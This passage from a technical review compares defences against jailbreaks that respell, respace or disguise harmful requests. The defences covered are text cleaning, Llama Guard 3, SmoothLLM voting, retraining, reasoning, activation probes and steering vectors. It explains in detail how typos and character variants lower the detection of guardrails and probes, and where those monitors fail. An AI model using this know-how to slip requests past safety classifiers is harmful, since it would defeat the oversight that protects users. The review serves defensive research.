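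Differences of less than 10 points mean little here because the judge models differ in which answers they label harmful. On 50 answers per setting, three judges labelled 34%, 48% and 36% of the undefended Llama's answers harmful, compared with 8%, 16% and 8% when Llama Guard 3 was added. That is a drop of at least 26 points with each judge.

### Cleaning the text

Li and colleagues rewrote altered prompts into a standard form and checked how often the models refused them again. Depending on the model, this restored refusal for 60% to 100% of prompts with digits in place of letters and 75% to 100% of those with odd capitals. For prompts with spaces inside words, it restored no refusals on four of the five models. The rate on the fifth, Gemma, was 33%, but that is one of three prompts, because the team had at most three to test. Two of Llama's rates also come from three prompts or fewer.

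A table of substitutions can turn "l0wer" back into "lower", and converting everything to lower case undoes the capitals. To repair "lo wer", a program has to work out which spaces to remove, because deleting them all would join all the words in the prompt.

For lookalikes and invisible characters, the best measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, not from guardrails. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine such detectors on English documents. They cleaned the text by deleting zero-width characters, replacing lookalikes from a table and then applying NFKC. Zero-width characters had made the documents unrecognisable to the detectors, but cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly and returned every detector to its usual performance. With lookalikes, cleaning brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its usual level. Collapsing runs of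 spaces also worked against extra spaces between words, which are easier to fix than a space inside a word.

The Unicode Consortium's full lookalike list, which has 1,861 entries that map to ASCII characters, did worse than Shill and Nandi's own table of 47 pairs. The full list removed 98% of the planted lookalikes and the short table only 62%, but detection recovered no better with the full list. The full list also rewrote 15% of the untouched documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and raised false alarms on human writing for four of the nine detectors, compared with none for the short table. It did worse partly because it maps several characters to one letter, so a lookalike of capital I becomes a lower-case l.

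Cleaning can also reduce false positives. One detector flagged 98% of human-written documents when they contained zero-width characters, and 1% after cleaning. A guardrail that treats odd characters as suspicious could similarly flag harmless text that a user has copied from elsewhere.

The effect of cleaning also depends on which text is cleaned. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, found that cleaning incoming text helped, but that cleaning the training data removed the altered examples the detector could have learned from. The final detector trains on raw text and cleans only incoming text.

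Translation is a more drastic kind of cleaning. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) translates non-English prompts into English before passing them to three classifiers, and reports 99.96% detection accuracy with an average delay of 47 milliseconds. These are the developers' own figures for a mixture of attacks, so they don't show how well translation works against character variants. The system also cuts each prompt to 64 tokens before classifying it. Fragmented text uses more tokens, so less of the prompt fits.

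### What cleaning does to legitimate text

NFKC flattens letter variants as well as superscripts. It turns both ℌ and ℍ into a plain H, though the Unicode Consortium notes that some characters of this kind carry meaning in mathematics. A formula that uses the two for different quantities no longer makes sense. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for checking automatic transcription, shows NFKC turning a Fraktur T into an ordinary one and the long s of old books into a modern s.

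Such losses usually don't matter for a guardrail, because they seldom affect whether a request is harmful. They matter more if the model also receives the cleaned copy and the user wants help with the formula or the old book. An operator could instead give the model the original, run the guardrail on both copies, and block the prompt if either looks unsafe. That doubles the guardrail's computation and can raise the false alarm rate. If each check flags 1% of harmless prompts, the two together will flag between 1% and 2%.

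Lookalike tables are riskier for people who write in non-Latin scripts. A table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones turns the Russian word сор ("litter") into "cop". Shill and Nandi's 15% applies to English documents, and almost any Russian sentence contains letters that such a table would replace. A more careful rule would replace letters only in words that mix scripts. It would repair "lоwer" with a Cyrillic о and leave Russian words unchanged, but it would miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

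Deleting characters can also damage legitimate text. The *DeBERTa-ConPara* pipeline strips combining marks and all Unicode format characters. Stripping the marks would turn both *pêche* ("peach") and *péché* ("sin") in French into *peche*. Removing the format characters would delete the non-joiners that Persian needs and the joiners inside emojis, splitting a family emoji into separate people.

Removing tag characters does the least harm to ordinary text, since the security company Robust Intelligence (2024) knows of no legitimate use for them beyond certain flag emojis. A filter that deletes them all would, for example, turn the flag of Scotland into a plain black flag.

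Rules written for particular languages can also flag harmless text. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AI payment agents, an input scanner caught lookalike characters, zero-width characters and full-width letters without a separate cleaning step. But on 50 harmless synthetic texts, its false alarms included Hebrew policy text that matched a rule for Hebrew commands. Fifty texts are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate for any one language, and public measurements of false alarms outside English are scarce.

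### Why did Llama Guard 3 do well?

Llama Guard 3 offered the best balance of protection and drawbacks in the comparison, though the team tried it on only two models. It raised over-refusal by 0.8 percentage points on both, or two questions in 250. The system-prompt reminder protected Llama about as well but raised over-refusal by 18.4 points. Llama Guard 3's main drawback is the computing power it needs, since at 8 billion parameters it is as large as the Llama model it protects.

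This looks very different from the 2025 test in which Hackett and colleagues found that character variants got past six guardrail products. Size may not be the deciding factor, although it is the obvious explanation because several of those products are far smaller. It couldn't explain why WildGuard did so much worse than Llama Guard 3 on full-width text, and a Polish study gives further reason for doubt.

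*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) tests guardrails on 900 Polish texts, most of them harmful, and on a second version of those texts with 1 to 20 character errors in each sentence, such as typos or missing accents. It scores each guardrail by macro F1, which combines misses and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.

| Guardrail | Plain text | With errors |
|---|---|---|
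| HerBERT, trained on the team's Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the same data | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as published | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.810 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |

HerBERT, a small BERT-based model built for Polish, lost 0.014, while Llama Guard 3 lost 0.107 after training on the same data. GPT-4.1 also lost much more than its smaller version. Polish isn't among the eight languages that Llama Guard supports, so the test suggests that familiarity with the language can matter more than size, at least for typos. The test included no invisible characters or letters from other scripts.

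The tasks also differ. Llama Guard 3 classifies requests by whether they are harmful, while several of the products Hackett and colleagues tested screen for attempts to override instructions. HarmBench requests do not necessarily contain such attempts.

Li and colleagues mostly used ordinary keyboard characters in their variants, while Hackett and colleagues included lookalikes and several kinds of invisible character. Llama Guard 3's good result on the former doesn't carry over to lookalikes and invisible characters.

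Finally, the two studies measure different outcomes. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 95% of its 40,530 inputs. Nearly all of these inputs must have been altered harmful prompts, since 200 requests in 200 versions each make 40,000. If the 5% it missed had been spread at random, at least one version of almost every request would have got past it. Yet only 10% of requests to Llama and 7% to Mistral ended in a harmful or partly harmful answer. Either the misses were concentrated on a few requests, or the models refused or misunderstood much of what got through. The share of requests with at least one undetected version could therefore be well above 10%.

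Llama Guard 3 may do worse in practice than on HarmBench, because HarmBench is public and guardrails can do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91% on public prompts to 34% on new ones.

The low over-refusal figure may also understate how often harmless users would be refused. XSTest questions are in ordinary spelling, so the 0.8 points don't cover harmless users who type badly, and the Russian test by Oblakov and colleagues suggests that odd spelling in itself makes Llama Guard 3 more likely to flag text as unsafe.

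### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Li and colleagues used ten copies with 10% of the characters changed. The defence suits attacks that attach an optimised string of near-gibberish to a request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, explains that such strings tend to stop working after small changes to their text.

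A respelled or respaced prompt has no single fragile string for SmoothLLM's random changes to break. Those changes can also split safety-related words, which weakens the refusal SmoothLLM is supposed to protect. In a separate test on 50 prompts, Llama refused most copies of 88% of the prompts, while Qwen-2.5 refused most copies of only 50%. Copies of the same request to Qwen-2.5 fell into two groups, with an average logit gap of 8.9 among those it refused and −0.5 among those it answered.

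SmoothLLM's failure rate depends on which requests are counted. Llama refused 180 of the 200 requests in their plain form. With SmoothLLM in place, 10 of those 180 got a harmful or partly harmful answer, which gives 10/180 = 5.6% by the original SmoothLLM paper's method. Llama answers the other 20 without any alteration, so the vote never takes place for them. Counting them as failures gives (10 + 20)/200 = 15.0%.

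Li and colleagues prefer the larger denominator, since a user who sends one of those 20 requests gets an answer regardless of the defence. But their 15.0% isn't quite comparable with the 37% for the undefended model. The 15.0% includes the 20 requests as failures because the model didn't refuse them, while the 37% includes only answers that a judge found at least partly harmful.

The mismatch is obvious for Qwen-2.5, whose attack success is 8% without a defence but 20.5% with SmoothLLM on the larger denominator. The second figure is higher because 32 requests that the model doesn't refuse in plain form count automatically as failures. Mistral refused only 104 requests in plain form, and its score with SmoothLLM is 20.2% on those requests but 58.5% on the larger denominator. For Llama, the rate comparable to the undefended 37% must lie between 5%, if none of its 20 answers to plain requests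 was harmful, and 15%, if all were. Either would be a large improvement.

Over-refusal fell on four of the five models, for example from 11.2% to 7.2% on Mistral, probably because a mistaken refusal is seldom the majority response. The model has to process ten copies of each prompt, which takes more computing.

### Retraining the model

If models fail on fragmented prompts because safety training lacks them, as the search of public alignment data suggested, adding such prompts to the training should restore refusals. Li and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce refusals, and with preference training, which trained it to favour a refusal over a harmful reply that an altered prompt had previously obtained. They rewrote half of the harmful training prompts with the kinds of changes used in the attack, and kept HarmBench out of the training set. Both methods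 adjusted only a small set of added weights.

Fine-tuning reduced attack success most on Gemma and Llama, but both models then refused two thirds of the harmless questions. On Mistral, attack success fell by only 4.5 points while over-refusal nearly tripled.

A low attack success rate can't show whether a model has learned to recognise altered harmful words or has just become more likely to refuse. The team used two measures together to tell these apart. Conv-Harm is the share of harmful prompts, among those where the model's logit gap favours refusal, for which a search can find inserted spaces that flip the gap towards compliance. Conv-Benign is the same share for harmless prompts that the model wrongly leans towards refusing.

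After a selective repair, Conv-Harm should fall and Conv-Benign should stay about the same. If both fall, the training has strengthened all refusals, including mistaken ones.

| Model and training | Conv-Harm, before → after | Conv-Benign, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fine-tuning | 100% → 6% | 100% → 13% |
| Mistral, fine-tuning | 94% → 22% | 96% → 4% |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuning | 79% → 55% | 64% → 67% |
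| Mistral, preference training | 94% → 90% | 96% → 91% |

Gemma and Mistral clearly fit the pattern of refusing everything. Qwen-3 comes closest to a selective repair, but its attack success fell only from 8.5% to 7.5%, a difference of two requests in 200. The 95% interval for its change in Conv-Benign is wide, from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 31, because few harmless prompts start out on the refusal side. Li and colleagues call Conv-Benign a candidate measure that others need to validate. Conv-Benign also inherits the weakness of the logit gap. Mistral's gap became much harder to flip, but the model's harmful answers hardly decreased.

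As a control, the team fine-tuned Llama on plain harmful prompts only. Conv-Harm fell by 49 points and over-refusal reached 67.6%, compared with 55 points and 66.8% when the training set included altered prompts. Most of the effect on Llama therefore seems to come from training it to refuse, whether or not the training prompts are altered. This weakens the team's conclusion that the missing examples are a necessary part of the cause.

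Preference training avoided the over-refusal but gave no stable gain. Its best result, a fall in attack success from 35% to 28% on Mistral, depended on chance. When the team repeated the training four times with fewer examples and different random seeds, attack success was 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%. In six further runs on Llama with more examples, it was between 35% and 42%, around the original 37%. Both sets of results apply to light retraining of small models, and a company that includes altered prompts throughout its safety training might do better.

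### Reasoning before the answer

When Qwen3-4B was set to write out its reasoning before answering, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 5.5% (11 of 200 requests) to 1.5% (3 of 200). The 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 0.4 to 7.6 percentage points, so reasoning probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The result also can't be compared directly with those for the other defences, because the starting rate in the main comparison was 8.5%.

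The reasoning texts suggest how it works. In the team's examples, the model first writes the broken word in its normal spelling, then recognises the request as dangerous and refuses. Among 154 reasoning texts, 99% of those that ended in refusal contained explicit reasoning about safety. Writing the word out gives the model the usual tokens again. Unlike a fixed rule, the model can use the rest of the sentence to decide which spaces belong.

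Asking for analysis in the system prompt is a less reliable substitute. On 50 altered prompts, it raised Mistral's refusal rate from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%, a difference of three prompts. Reasoning also makes every answer slower and more expensive, even to harmless questions. The main comparison gives no over-refusal figure for reasoning, so it is unclear whether a model that reasons about odd spelling also refuses more harmless prompts that contain typos.

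## Do activation probes still detect harmful intent when the spelling changes?

A probe takes less compute than written reasoning or a vote over ten copies, because it reads activations the model already produces. It also works with the model's own tokens, so the filter and the model can't split the text differently. If a model can interpret a misspelled request, its activations should contain the meaning, and a probe should be able to detect it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) of the security company Zenity tested this with ordinary typing errors and found that detection depends heavily on which tokens the probe reads.

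### Why one token can mislead a probe

Many probes read only the activation at the last token of the user's message. The model can attend to every earlier token as it writes its answer, so it can answer as before even if that one activation changes a great deal.

In a harmless example from Zenity Labs, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of "Crance", and it treated the word as "France" and answered Paris. But at the token a probe would read, the misspelling rotated the activation by 44 degrees, more than the roughly 35 degrees that typically separate the activations of two different prompts there.

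A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The score depends on how closely the activation points in the direction of the weights. Suppose the weights have length 1, the activation has length 10 and points 30 degrees away from them, and the probe flags any score above 5. The score is 10 × cos 30° = 8.7, so the probe flags the message. A typo that turns the activation another 5 degrees away lowers the score only to 8.2, but one that turns it another 50 degrees away lowers the score to 10 × cos 80° = 1.7, and the probe doesn't flag the message.

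A large rotation doesn't always change the score, because the activation can turn around the probe's direction without moving away from it. The angle only limits the possible change. If an activation x of length R rotates by an angle θ to x', then

|w · (x' − x)| ≤ 2R‖w‖ sin(θ/2)

where w is the vector of weights. At 50 degrees the limit is 85% of the highest score that an activation of that length could get. At 5 degrees it is 9%.

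### How far the effect of a typo spreads

David and colleagues replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard in 100 harmless prompts of 100 to 300 words. They compared the activations at four layers in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the token with the typo, the activation rotated by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, while its length hardly changed.

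In Llama, the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens of the typo at all four layers. The other two models showed a similar decline, although Qwen's was less smooth at the middle layers. The measured rotation was 43 to 56 degrees at the typo itself, although the paper's discussion gives that range for the last token of the message. A typo ten tokens before the end rotated Llama's activation at the last token by only 4.7 degrees.

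When a change comes at the very end, no text follows it over which the effect could fade. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop rotated the last activation by 7.9 degrees, and using a more unusual symbol rotated it by 26.4 degrees. The effects of errors also add up, with two typos some distance apart having 1.8 to 2 times the effect of the first alone.

David and colleagues explain the decline as dilution, in which each later token draws on many earlier ones and the wrong one contributes less and less. The model may also correct the error, and either process could produce the same curve. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), which tested models on code and mathematics, identifies implicit noise removal as a key reason for their robustness but doesn't trace it to particular parts of the model.

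### How detection can fall by 12 points and AUC by half a point

For the detection test, the team trained a linear probe on plain messages from 29 public datasets. The collection contains 168,440 messages, about a third of them malicious (prompt injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and scams). The probe used Llama's last-layer activation at the last token of each message. The team then added an average of 3.3 character errors to each test message, mostly near the end. These errors were typos, a misplaced capital and wrong final punctuation. The team doesn't claim this combination matches how people really type.

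With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives (false alarms), the true-positive rate (the share of malicious messages caught) fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. With 5% false positives allowed, it fell from 99.5% to 96.7%. The area under the curve (AUC), the measure Li and colleagues applied to the logit gap, fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925.

The two results are compatible because the AUC compares every malicious message with every harmless one, while the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate depends only on the top of the ranking. Suppose an operator has 100 malicious and 1,000 harmless messages and accepts 10 false positives. Twelve malicious messages that used to score above the threshold now fall below it, and each now scores below 46 more harmless messages than before. The true-positive rate therefore falls by 12 points. The AUC falls by only 0.55 points, because the order has changed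 in 12 × 46 = 552 of the 100,000 pairs of a malicious and a harmless message. The twelve messages still score higher than about 95% of the harmless ones, but the operator misses them because they are below the threshold.

The individual scores in Zenity's test fit this explanation. The median malicious message kept almost the same score, but scores for the worst-affected 5% fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a drop barely shows in an average over all messages.

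Resetting the threshold can't repair the loss, because the 85.4% already assumes a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the altered text. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more easily fixed failure, in which unfamiliar prompts damage a safety score's calibration and make an old threshold less useful before they damage the ranking. If every score fell by the same amount, for example, the AUC would not change and a lower threshold would restore detection. In Zenity's test, however, some malicious messages scored below harmless ones, and changing the threshold does not change that order.

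### Reading more than one token

David and colleagues compared five probe designs on these clustered errors and on scattered errors, with a keyboard typo in every second word. The scattered errors are a stress test, not a model of normal typing. The table shows how much the true-positive rate fell at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | Loss, clustered errors | Loss, scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
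| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network (MLP), average over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax, strongest signals from all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A more powerful classifier doesn't help if it also reads only the last token. A small neural network at that position lost 12.5 points on clustered errors, about as much as the linear probe. Reading more tokens does help, because if 3 tokens in a message of 100 contain errors, they make up only 3% of an even average.

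If half the words contain errors, however, about half the average comes from damaged tokens. David and colleagues say this is why the MLP probe went from the smallest loss to the largest. The attention and MultiMax probes can give more weight to tokens that still carry a clear signal. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the 16-token probe also takes an even average and lost only 4.5 points. The MLP probe also processes each token before averaging and had a different training procedure, and either could have made it more fragile.

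The last-token probe did better on scattered errors than on clustered ones, probably because the clustered errors target the last word and final punctuation, while a typo in every second word reaches the last word only about half the time.

Last-token probes also fail on prompts without typos. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes on plain prompts in three models. The probes caught most plain harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks, even when earlier tokens contained evidence of harm that a probe could detect.

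### Repairing a last-token probe

An operator who already uses a last-token probe can keep the design and retrain it. David and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

They first trained the probe on text with a random mixture of errors in each message. This recovered about 70% of the loss and had almost no effect on results for plain messages.

The second repair has the probe read the model's activations at a point further from the spelling errors. The model first processes the user's message and stores the intermediate results in a KV cache. The system then adds about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text in a separate block, and the probe reads the activations at the last of these tokens, where the effect of a typo has largely faded. The system discards the added text before the model answers from the cached results, so the text doesn't affect the answer.

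| Linear probe | Caught, plain text | Caught, clustered errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Trained on altered text | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Reads after the added text | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

Reading later doesn't require predicting which errors users will make. It adds less than 4 milliseconds when the model handles one request at a time, and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32. The team reports the repair only for clustered errors, so it's unclear how much it would help with scattered ones.

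### Unfamiliar messages do more damage than typos

In the main tests, the probe had trained on other messages from the same datasets. To see how it handled unfamiliar material, David and colleagues trained it on all but one dataset, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. The original linear probe's accuracy fell from over 99% to 77.5% on messages with no added errors. It flagged more than 99% of the messages in one harmless dataset of conversations about software tools.

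Seven of the datasets contain both malicious and harmless messages. On these, the probe caught an average of only 38.9% of malicious messages at a 1% false positive rate, and clustered errors reduced this to 35.4%. This average drop of 3.5 points, compared with the earlier 12, includes datasets where the probe caught almost nothing even without clustered errors. For example, it caught 0.5% of the plain attacks from AgentDojo. On the two datasets where the probe still worked well, clustered errors reduced its detection rate by 8.1 and 11.2 points.

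Reading after the added text raised detection of plain messages from 38.9% to 47.2%, but it didn't reduce the loss from typos, which was 4.5 points with this repair and 3.5 without it. The repair is still worth having because it leaves detection of messages with typos at about 43% instead of 35%, but the near-complete recovery in the main test doesn't extend to unfamiliar messages.

### Did the answers stay the same?

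The argument that probes are more fragile than the model depends on the model's behaviour staying the same. To check this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare 594 pairs of answers to plain and altered prompts from the three models. Claude judged that the model had understood both prompts as the same request in 94.6% of pairs. The answers were equivalent in substance in 82% to 96% of cases with clustered errors and 50% to 76% with scattered errors, depending on the model and whether the prompt was malicious.

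With clustered errors, 82% of answers stayed the same for Llama, the only model in the detection test, so nearly one in five changed. In 27 of the 294 malicious pairs with either kind of error, the response switched between refusing and complying, and 15 of those switches were towards compliance. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) also found in *Can Typos Cause Harm?* that ordinary typos and paraphrases can affect a model's safety behaviour.

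David and colleagues didn't match the messages the probe missed to Llama's answers. If Llama still refused most of them, the 12 points overstate the practical danger. However, another detector did worse on attacks that succeeded than on those that failed. Luo and colleagues tested a score based on Llama's attention patterns on 100 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak text. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that failed anyway and only 4 of the 27 that succeeded. The wrappers weren't character variants and 27 successes is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to report a probe's misses separately for prompts that got a harmful answer.

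### Broken words and deliberate changes

The rotation of 43 to 56 degrees measures the effect of replacing one token with another, not of splitting a word into more tokens, because the team chose typos that left the affected word with the same number of tokens. Li and colleagues studied words that break into more pieces, where the rotation could be larger or smaller, or spread over several tokens. The only related measurement is for a missing space after punctuation, which can change how the text splits. Ten tokens later, it had rotated the last activation by 3.4 degrees, slightly less than an ordinary typo did. The errors in the detection test may also have changed the number of tokens, but the study doesn't separate that effect from the others. It includes no lookalike or invisible characters.

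*Character-level perturbations amplify LLM jailbreak attacks* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to deliberate evasion. According to David and colleagues, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the harmful keywords in AdvBench requests, then changed characters in those words. Probe accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% across four open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Vicuna). This drop is in accuracy rather than in detection at a fixed false-positive rate, so it can't show whether targeted changes do more damage than Zenity's ordinary typos.

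The 12-point loss was measured only at the last layer of one model. A probe at an earlier layer might lose less, because Aswal and Jaiswal's probe failed on respelled requests only in the later layers of a similar Llama model.

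## Do steering vectors keep their effect when the prompt changes?

A steering vector changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them, so an operator could use a steering vector to strengthen refusal on prompts that a filter has missed. Altered text could interfere when the operator makes the vector, when the system decides whether to add it, and when the model responds to it.

### A difference between two averages

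Most steering vectors come from two contrasting sets of examples. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made one for refusal from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the model's activation for each request at one layer and one token position, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests

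Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the steering vector, (3, 0). Adding this vector to a new activation of (2, 1) at a steering strength of 1 gives (5, 1), which should make refusal more likely. A strength of −1 gives (−1, 1), which should make it less likely.

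Cheng and colleagues looked for the best position among the tokens that the chat format adds after the user's request. The best position was the last token in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from last in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth from last in Qwen 3 8B. Respelling the request doesn't change these tokens, but it can change their activations.

A common variant, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses pairs of examples. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) ran each multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. They averaged the differences between the activations at the answer letter. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so the topic of the question largely cancels out.

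Both methods normally build the vector from examples in ordinary spelling. If the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones is different when the harmful requests are respelled, that vector will push the model's activations partly in the wrong direction.

### Always-on and triggered steering

In the simplest design, the system adds the vector to every prompt. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) uses steering to fill a model's reasoning with jargon so that competitors can't easily train on it. The paper argues that this steering is harder to undo than a style instruction, because a user can tell the model to ignore an instruction but can't remove the vector through a prompt.

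The user's prompt still affects the activation to which the system adds the vector. Suppose a model refuses when its activation scores above 6 along the refusal direction. A plain harmful request scores 9, the same request respelled scores 2, and a harmless question scores 1. Steering that adds 3 raises the respelled request only to 5, so the model still answers it. Steering that adds 6 raises the respelled request to 8 and the harmless question to 7, so the model refuses both.

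Triggered steering is meant to avoid this drawback by adding the vector only when the activations meet a condition. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, conditional activation steering (CAST), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. CAST compares the current activation with a stored condition vector and steers if the two are similar enough. The team adapted CAST to choose the sign of the steering strength and built a second version, K-CAST, which chooses the sign by a vote among the most similar stored examples.

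Choosing the steering sign for each prompt can help a lot. Llama 3.2 3B got 77.8% of a set of logic problems right without steering, 81.0% with CAST and 92.6% with K-CAST. No fixed steering strength improved its balance of accuracy and bias.

But the trigger is a kind of probe, and David and colleagues showed that a few typos can cause errors in a probe that reads only the last token. If the trigger misses a respelled harmful request, the system doesn't add the steering vector. If the trigger also sets the vector's sign, a wrong reading is worse than a miss, because the vector then pushes the model away from the behaviour the operator wants.

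Always-on steering has no trigger for a prompt to evade, and one finding suggests that its effect may not depend much on which tokens the model attends to. Cheng and colleagues steered three models while keeping all attention scores (the numbers that set how much each token draws on the others) at their unsteered values, and performance fell by only 8.83%. Steering for refusal therefore seems to work mostly by changing the information that attention passes along. But the fixed scores came from the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when respelling changes them.

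### Fixed strength, changed prompts

An operator has to choose a steering strength before knowing what users will type. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this restriction in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, which compares four ways of making steering vectors on eight behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. For each method, they chose the strength that worked best on separate plain questions, then kept it fixed while they changed the prompts.

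Every question had two possible answers. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the desired behaviour, so guessing gives about 0.5. To measure how much survives a change, they compute

retention = score on changed prompts / score on plain prompts

The table gives CAA's scores on two of the behaviours. The role prompt tells the model that an independent AI governance body is evaluating it. The changed template labels the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B. Base64 encodes the whole text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, so "lower" becomes "bG93ZXI=".

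| Behaviour and model | Plain, unsteered | Plain, steered | Role prompt, steered | Changed template, steered | Base64, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Hallucination, Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
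| Refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Refusal, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Refusal, Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

On the hallucination task, the score for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.78 to 0.67 with the role prompt (86% retention) and to 0.72 with the changed template (92% retention). On the refusal task, the role prompt raised the score in three of the four models. Qwen2.5-7B's hallucination score did not fall, but steering had barely lifted it above chance before the prompt changed.

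The fall from 0.78 may not be real. The paper's plain-prompt results for Llama-2-7B-Chat are identical for hallucination and another behaviour, corrigibility, for the unsteered model and all four methods, so one set is probably a copy of the other. A test in which Ding and colleagues made the vectors from only 10% of the examples also suggests an error. Scores on the two tasks in the table changed by at most 0.05 for every other combination of model and task. For hallucination on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two methods rose from 0.36 to about 0.7, while CAA fell from 0.78 to 0.69. If CAA's true plain-prompt score is close to 0.69, the role prompt barely lowered it and the changed template did not lower it.

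These two tasks also seem to have only 50 questions each, since accuracy comes in steps of 0.02 except where the paper averages several runs. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

A larger problem is that retention doesn't isolate the effect of steering. On the refusal task, steering raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 0.65 to 0.77. If a changed prompt cancelled that gain and left the model at 0.65, retention would still be 84% (0.65/0.77), and Ding and colleagues count retention of at least 80% as robust. The paper gives no unsteered scores for the changed prompts, so the higher refusal scores with the role prompt may come from the role prompt alone.

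Of the eight combinations of method and model that Ding and colleagues tested with every kind of prompt change, only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness test. It passed because its score on unchanged prompts was only 0.58. Its worst score on changed prompts was 83% of that, at 0.48, which is slightly below chance.

The models are also old by the standards of 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the first Gemma and Qwen2.5 from 2024.

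### Encoded text and translation

Base64 had the most consistent effect. Ding and colleagues tested CAA and one other method on both tasks and all four models, and all 16 scores with Base64 were between 0.46 and 0.51. They conclude that steering can be brittle even when a change to the prompt preserves its meaning.

But the scores fit a simpler explanation, that the models couldn't read the questions. A model that can't read a question will score about 0.5 with or without steering. Base64 also changes the text far more than a character variant does, because it leaves no word intact and the model has to decode everything before answering. A newer model that can decode Base64 might respond to steering as usual.

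Activation measurements from one of these failures support this explanation. Ding and colleagues measured how far steering for refusal moved the last token's activation in Llama-2-13B-Chat. The average shift grew from 54.7 on plain prompts to 62.4 on Base64 prompts, and its direction became more consistent across prompts. Even with this larger shift, steering was less effective at producing the intended answer, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.49.

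Translating the prompt into Chinese is more like using a character variant, because it changes nearly every token but leaves text that a model may still understand. On the refusal task, CAA's score fell from 0.77 to 0.72 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 0.75 to 0.67 in Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 0.66 to 0.56 in Qwen2.5-7B, and rose from 0.58 to 0.60 in Gemma-7B. These changes are much smaller than most of the Base64 changes, which suggests that steering works better when the model can still understand the prompt. The same control is missing here, though, and the Llama 2 models may have understood Chinese less well than English.

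### Steering that is safe only on plain prompts

Steering can also keep its intended effect while a side effect gets worse. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. They tried five methods, each trained to keep the models refusing harmful requests.

They then tested 100 harmful requests on their own and with each of 25 jailbreak texts in front, which gave 2,500 jailbreak prompts. The safety score is 1 minus the answers' harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's guardrail. The table shows the results for the difference between two averages.

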